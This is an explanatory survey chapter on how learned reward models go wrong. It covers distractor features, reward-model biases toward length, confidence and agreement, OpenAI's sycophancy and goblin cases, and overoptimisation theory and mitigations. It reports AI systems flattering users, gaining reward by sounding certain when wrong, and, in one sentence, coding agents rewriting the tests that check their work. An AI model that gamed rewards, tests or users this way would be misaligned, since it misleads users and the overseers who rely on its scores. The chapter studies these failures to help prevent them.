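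Joint angles and joint speeds don't affect the true reward for reaching, and Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractor features. Removing all of them improved the reaching policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does matter and the model had used it wrongly. In the scratching task, the reward model failed even without distractors, and neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

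Policies performed much worse when the simulated raters were imperfect, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some raters followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and others flipped one label in ten, gave slightly less weight to earlier rewards, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. The Boltzmann raters and those who skipped pairs produced reward models that were at least as accurate on new pairs as the models learned from perfect raters. In theory, Boltzmann errors help a learner that has unlimited data. Across these tests, accuracy was a poor guide to policy performance. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse policies than models with 98.5 percent that had learned from less data.

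The reward model also needs to observe what people judge. In a further feeding test, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4 percent of the time when it could not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the policy's inability to observe the food.

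Tien and colleagues selected tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results do not show how common it is. They also fixed the set of comparisons before training the policy. Christiano and colleagues instead have people keep comparing the policy's latest behaviour, so these people would have seen the spinning arm and could have rated it lower. Tien and colleagues consider repeated comparisons promising but explored them only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the training data, but this made performance worse.

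### Asking people for their reasons

Hwang and colleagues add the missing information by asking for a short reason with each choice, such as "because the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a trainable network to turn each clip into a vector φ, and a fixed language model to turn the task description and the reason into vectors *z* and ψ. The reward for a clip is the inner product φ · *z*. The method then splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

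φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training adjusts the network until the reward from φ_reason alone predicts the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from φ_rest towards the same value for both clips, so that only the stated reason can account for the choice.

In a single task, the network could still cheat by representing redness in the direction for "larger". That becomes harder when the same reason occurs in tasks where the larger object has different colours. The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still gave a higher score to the clip with the larger cube. The table gives the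 results for picking:

| Method | Position data, two tasks | Camera images, two tasks | Camera images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the picking task only | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Comparisons from all the tasks | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an additional prediction target | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 71% | 96% |

An accuracy of 17 percent is far below chance, so that model was mostly following colour. With images from four tasks instead of two, accuracy rose to 53 percent even without reasons, which suggests that more varied data alone partly fixes the problem. Reasons did not help in every case, since in the four-task test with position data, the stricter version reached 86 percent on pulling, compared with 91 percent for the model without reasons.

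People would not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy on picking was 78 percent in the test with position data, close to the 82 percent with all the reasons. In another set of tasks, the misleading feature was the background colour, and the reasons varied from one comparison to the next. On a pushing task with swapped backgrounds, an ordinary reward model was right 23 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the looser version of ReCouPLe.

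The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation and generated the reasons automatically. In the cube tasks, every reason named the correct feature. Real people may not know why they prefer something, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons can be unreliable and costly to collect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends that developers of language models run deliberate experiments rather than rely only on passively collected comparisons. In the toy-box example, that would mean showing people some large blue boxes.

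### Length, confidence and agreement

Good answers are often longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones, so a reward model can predict many human choices from these features rather than the content. To test whether a model relies on one of these features, researchers change that feature in an answer, keep the rest as similar as they can, and check whether the score changes.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five public reward models, one older and four close to the best available. They first tested for length bias on school mathematics questions, where each model had to rank a correct answer above a wrong one. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded, a sign that the model was rewarding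 length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Among wrong answers, every model preferred those that expressed no doubt. A policy trained on such a reward can score higher by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

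Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a user's suggestion to each question. The models favoured wrong suggestions in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The best model, at 24 percent, favoured correct suggestions 96 percent of the time. The older model, at 63 percent, favoured correct suggestions 60 percent of the time, so whether the user was right made almost no difference to how often it favoured the suggestion.

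The audit also found previously undescribed biases in reward models. Scores depended on the correct answer's position in a list of options and on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation between score and writing style averaged only about 0.1, but its magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so the biases may be larger or smaller in open-ended conversation.

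### Which biases come from people?

A biased reward model may be faithfully reproducing its raters' preferences. To test this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) collected human and model judgements of the same answers. A language model rewrote answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, or vagueness. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. Four reward models trained on the same public data scored the same pairs.

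Over all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of cases. The cause differed from one feature to another:

- **Lists.** The models preferred structured answers in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people liked them nearly as much, and the two disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. In the training data, when just one of two answers had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. This bias is largely human.
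- **Jargon and vagueness.** The models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs, so a coin toss would have predicted people's choices better. The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon, with people choosing the answer that used it 54.4 percent of the time. Most of this bias comes from the reward model.
- **Agreement with the user.** The reward models chose agreeable answers about as often as people did overall, though not always in the same pairs. Chatbots acting as judges chose them about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

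On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Causal confusion is a likely explanation. Jargon may often accompany expertise in the training data, and a model that learns to reward jargon will still reward it when the expertise is missing. However, the comparison is imperfect because the people in the study did not label the training data, and a feature may be more noticeable when it is almost the only difference between two answers.

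Agreement has a longer history as a human bias. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this finding and work out when such a preference enters the reward. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they consider every pair of one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. If *p* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the bias is

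B = average of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and data is unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is above zero. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The agreeing answers win 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of choosing them are 0.41 in the first nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, and the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

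Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

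Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. If so, developers could reduce the bias by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers, but the researchers did not test this.

### Removing one bias at a time

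Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the model to keep rejecting that answer. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists. The models had not favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did, so the correction made them penalise those features too much.

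Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations instead. For each bias, they averaged the activations for answers with the feature and for answers without it. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and removed the part of every activation that lies along it. This reduced the length and doubt biases, and in several models the position bias, while accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed close to 70 percent. The method did not work for sycophancy. Making a model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with users who were right, probably because its representation of agreement overlaps with its representation of useful information.

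Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. They calculated the smallest one that keeps a fully trained policy from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model on a given prompt. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, it is

penalty = τ ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if this is negative

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*r*/τ) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. The calculation requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit any detector's errors.

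A correction that works as intended can still cause a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a strong reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

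The likely explanation is that reward models already score expressions of doubt lower and, because caveats take words, the length penalty pushed the policy further towards dropping them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias from the reward shifts the optimization pressure to another.

They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The result depends on what a policy trained with the corrected reward will write, and the set may not include such answers. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting these biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, then measuring the length, confidence and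 sycophancy of the resulting answers together. This would still miss any side effects that nobody thought to measure.

The same limitation applies to audits of reward models, since researchers can vary only the features they have thought of. Some methods search for biases without a list of features chosen in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores that one reward model gave to 50 pairs of answers, tested those explanations on altered answers, and identified six candidate biases. Its developers then trained reward models to resist these biases, and the models improved on two tests of bias. But a search over 50 pairs will probably miss a feature that appears in only a small share of answers.

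### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted behaviors that reached ChatGPT users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, and the model then began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and started restoring the previous version on April 28.

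The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI described this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up also comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

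Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Like the new reward, that trial partly measured whether users approve of an answer, so it was a poor way to detect excessive approval-seeking. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because the users' response was positive, which it later called the wrong decision.

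The account establishes that the behaviour occurred and that the usual tests missed it, but it provides weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, the company would have to train the same model with and without that signal, and it reported no such experiment.

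The second case is a harmless habit, which OpenAI investigated more thoroughly than the first. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so its responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

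The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which partly explains the creature words. OpenAI also compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. This figure is a share of datasets, not of individual answers, and it does not show how large the difference in score was. The pattern is consistent with causal confusion, in which creature words appeared alongside the playful style that the developers wanted and came to be rewarded in their own right.

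OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The company describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning makes mentions of the creatures more common, some of the model's answers become examples for later training, and the next model learns the habit by imitation. A reward for one personality can therefore affect a model that never had it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

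OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

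This evidence is stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and followed the habit during training. Only the developer has access to the reward scores, the training data and a large sample of real conversations, so outsiders could hardly have traced the habit to its source. But OpenAI does not describe a second training run without the suspect reward. The fall in mentions of goblins after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality does not confirm the cause, because that personality had produced two thirds of them and retiring it would have lowered the count whatever the cause. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured goblins over other playful images.

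Word counts also need a suitable comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the situation requires, and recommends comparing a model's text with writing for a similar purpose and audience. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it found that most of its models' references to frogs were legitimate.

Companies choose which failures to publish, so we cannot tell from these two cases how often rewards produce unintended habits. These cases may also be unusually easy to notice, because users can recognise flattery or an irrelevant mention of a goblin without knowing the right answer to their question. A bias towards confident wrong answers is harder for them to spot. The company traced the creature words to a reward, but a habit reinforced by training is not necessarily a goal that the model pursues.

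## What does strong optimisation do to a nearly correct reward?

A reward model can score ordinary answers almost correctly and still judge the best ones poorly. An answer can get a very high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers are far more common among the top scores than elsewhere. If training optimises the score hard enough, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

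### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling. The policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores each answer as its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. The reward model therefore overrates the chosen answer by 1.25 points on average, although its average error over all answers is zero. A developer who could see true quality would pick an answer with an average quality of 1.77 instead of 1.25.

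Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed quality and error. The expected share of any gain in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. Errors of this kind make selection less effective but never harmful, because a higher score always means higher expected quality.

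Another reward model might score 99 answers in 100 exactly right but overrate the remaining one by at least 10 points, and sometimes by far more. The chance that it overrates an answer by more than *t* points is 1/*t*² for any *t* of at least 10. These errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They are again independent of quality.

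| Answers sampled | True quality of the chosen answer, normal errors | True quality of the chosen answer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

A sample of 16 answers has an 85 percent chance of containing no overrated ones, in which case the heavy-tailed model picks the best answer. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten overrated answers, and the model usually picks the one with the largest error, whose quality is close to average.

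A test on ordinary pairs would not reveal this danger. The heavy-tailed model ranks 99 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with 75 percent for the model with normal errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about simulators for training policies. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step, and a policy can learn to repeat that step.

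### Measuring how far a policy has moved

RLHF penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀, and researchers also use it to measure the amount of optimisation:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*.

For best-of-*n* sampling the divergence has an exact value if no two answers tie. Let *q* be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that a given answer outscores. Choosing the best of *n* multiplies the probability of that answer by *nq*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor, over the answers chosen, is

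KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For *n* = 1,000 it is 5.91 nats, so sampling about 60 times as many answers roughly triples the divergence. The formula depends only on *n*, so the divergence in each row of the table is the same for both reward models. KL divergence measures how strongly the developer selected among answers, but not whether the selection improved them.

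### The 2022 scaling experiment

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with learned reward models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

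The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- **Best-of-*n* sampling:** R = *d*(α − β*d*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gold score of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain has disappeared by 55 nats.

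The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the proxies, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

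Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting either score.

Independent normal errors cannot explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

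The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for people. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy rated a sponge the best of 10 answers, a tornado the best of 100 and a pothole the best of 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. The curves therefore show the gap between two reward models, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

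### Later scaling results

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

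Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers. In the model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so labels reveal nothing about answers outside the comparisons. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant answer among those 2*M*.

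This ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37 percent. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller divergence wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The researchers tested the prediction with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of *M* and 57.1 percent for *M* itself. Ln *M* explained 99.0 percent, so this test barely distinguishes it from its square root, although the square root fit better in tests with the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random errors changed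 a third of the labels. But all the labels came from a reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Current systems can also game a reward in ways the 2022 policies could not. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. A smooth curve from weaker models may not predict when such a strategy appears.

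### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, improving a policy by one reward can never make it worse by the other.

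In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot never acts at random, but hackable if it can. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 by both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 by the proxy, but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

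Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. If the robot can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same is true if the robot can choose only among nearly optimal policies. The proof relies on being able to adjust a policy slightly in every direction. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

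For a finite set of policies, the same researchers proved that a safe proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and if the true reward and a safe proxy both give the two policies different values, the proxy must rank them in the same order as the true reward.

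A proxy reward counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the reversal or hard to find. This includes cases where a policy with a low proxy reward is excellent, which are much less worrying than cases where a policy with a high proxy reward is bad. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against reversals for almost every learned reward, but it does not show that optimising such a reward will cause harm.

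*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which optimising a proxy is certain to cause harm. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy omits at least one. In the paper's example, a website's value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. With each attribute at 5, the total value is 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

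The harm depends on every attribute using some of a limited resource, so that reducing an omitted attribute always leaves more for those the proxy rewards. The loss can provably become arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains in other attributes cannot make up for an extreme loss. An omitted attribute that needs none of the resource would not have to decline.

### When a KL penalty fails

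Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL penalty in RLHF can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. In that case, for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy can reach the target without being any better than the starting one.

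In the earlier heavy-tailed example, answers with an error above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million and an average error of 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.5 percent of the time gains 10 points of reward with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the original policy. It could gain the same 10 points with a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats by giving answers with errors above a million, far less often. True quality does not change, because these answers are of average quality. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

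Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality as far as the developer likes if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, if jargon raises the score but makes answers worse, quality and error are not independent.

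They then examined the scores of two open reward models, which mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would score far too highly. Producing the most overrated input they found 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 points of reward. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search could have missed more extreme inputs. The theorem also shows only that the penalty allows bad policies, and training may not find them. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure.

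### Early stopping, ensembles and fresh feedback

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not raise the peak. It did raise the proxy score, which made the results look better than they were. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

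The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so developers who want to stop there need a better judge, such as a person, to check answers during training. The theory from Aouad and colleagues describes how the KL limit should grow with the data, but the limit also depends on *p*, which nobody can measure directly.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Developers can distrust a high score when the models disagree about it. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from comparisons in which the larger box was red, they may all reward redness, and their agreement would not show that the score is right.

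Fresh feedback gives the reward model examples of what the policy has started to do. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting a training run into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances *d* add up, the final gold score increases by β*d* ln *k*. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four stages would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24 at the distance where it originally peaked. They did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold if the stages keep getting shorter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, a person can avoid losses by updating the proxy at regular intervals.

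The guarantee can be easier to reach if it covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. It gives conditions under which the repaired reward does not reverse their order.

Because people's time is limited, *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them for feedback on the answers where the starting model and the reward model disagree most. Disagreement is measured as the difference between an answer's standardised reward and its standardised log-probability under the starting model. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, which the starting model was unlikely to produce. Neither model's training had included that type of harm. Feedback on such answers improved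 results on two alignment tasks. But the method assumes that the starting model is usually right, and it will miss bad answers that the starting model is likely to produce and the reward model scores highly.

Dann and colleagues search for simulator errors that a policy could exploit. One algorithm looks for the policy for which the simulator's value estimate is most wrong, and another improves the simulator on the situations that policy visits. In control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They argue that the same approach applies to learned rewards, though these experiments tested simulators.

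### Optimising against a set of rewards

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by how well it works for an existing reference policy. A proxy is *r*-correlated if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition requires both rewards to have finite variance, which excludes the heavy-tailed example. The definition also doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits.

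Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) penalises a policy for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of the policy's visit frequencies to the reference policy's and subtracts 1. This divergence is more sensitive than KL to actions that become many times more common.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The policy maximises its return under the worst of these rewards. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

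*r g* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *g*²)

where *g* is the trained policy's average proxy reward. The guarantee requires the assumed correlation to be correct and the policy to stay within situations that the reference policy visits.

This guarantee is cautious, as best-of-*n* sampling with normal errors shows. The correlation in that example is 0.71. Choosing the best of 4 answers is guaranteed to give an improvement of at least 0.39, but the guarantee for the best of 16 is −0.19, so choosing from 16 could make things worse. With normal errors, the actual improvements are 0.73 and 1.25. A developer who maximised the guarantee would stop at three or four answers and lose much of the benefit whenever the errors were harmless.

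The new method penalises weakly correlated proxies more heavily than ORPO does. With a standardised proxy whose correlation is *r*, it weights the penalty by √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, whereas ORPO uses √(1 − *r*²). The weights are 2.29 and 0.92 respectively at *r* = 0.4, and 0.48 and 0.44 at *r* = 0.9. The new method also subtracts *g*² from the χ² penalty.

The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments, with five training runs in each. They searched over values of *r* and kept the one with the best worst-case return:

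| Environment | Chosen correlation *r* |
|---|---|
| Traffic control | 0.3 |
| Pandemic response | 0.7 |
| Glucose monitoring | 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.4 |
| Language-model training | 0.4 |

In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political costs, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. In the language-model task, the proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward from one with 8 billion. The new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on true reward. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

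The method optimises worst-case return, so an improvement there is unsurprising. The results on true reward are more informative, but they show that the extra caution did little harm to performance, not that it greatly improved it. A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when those features were correct, but did less well when the true reward included others.

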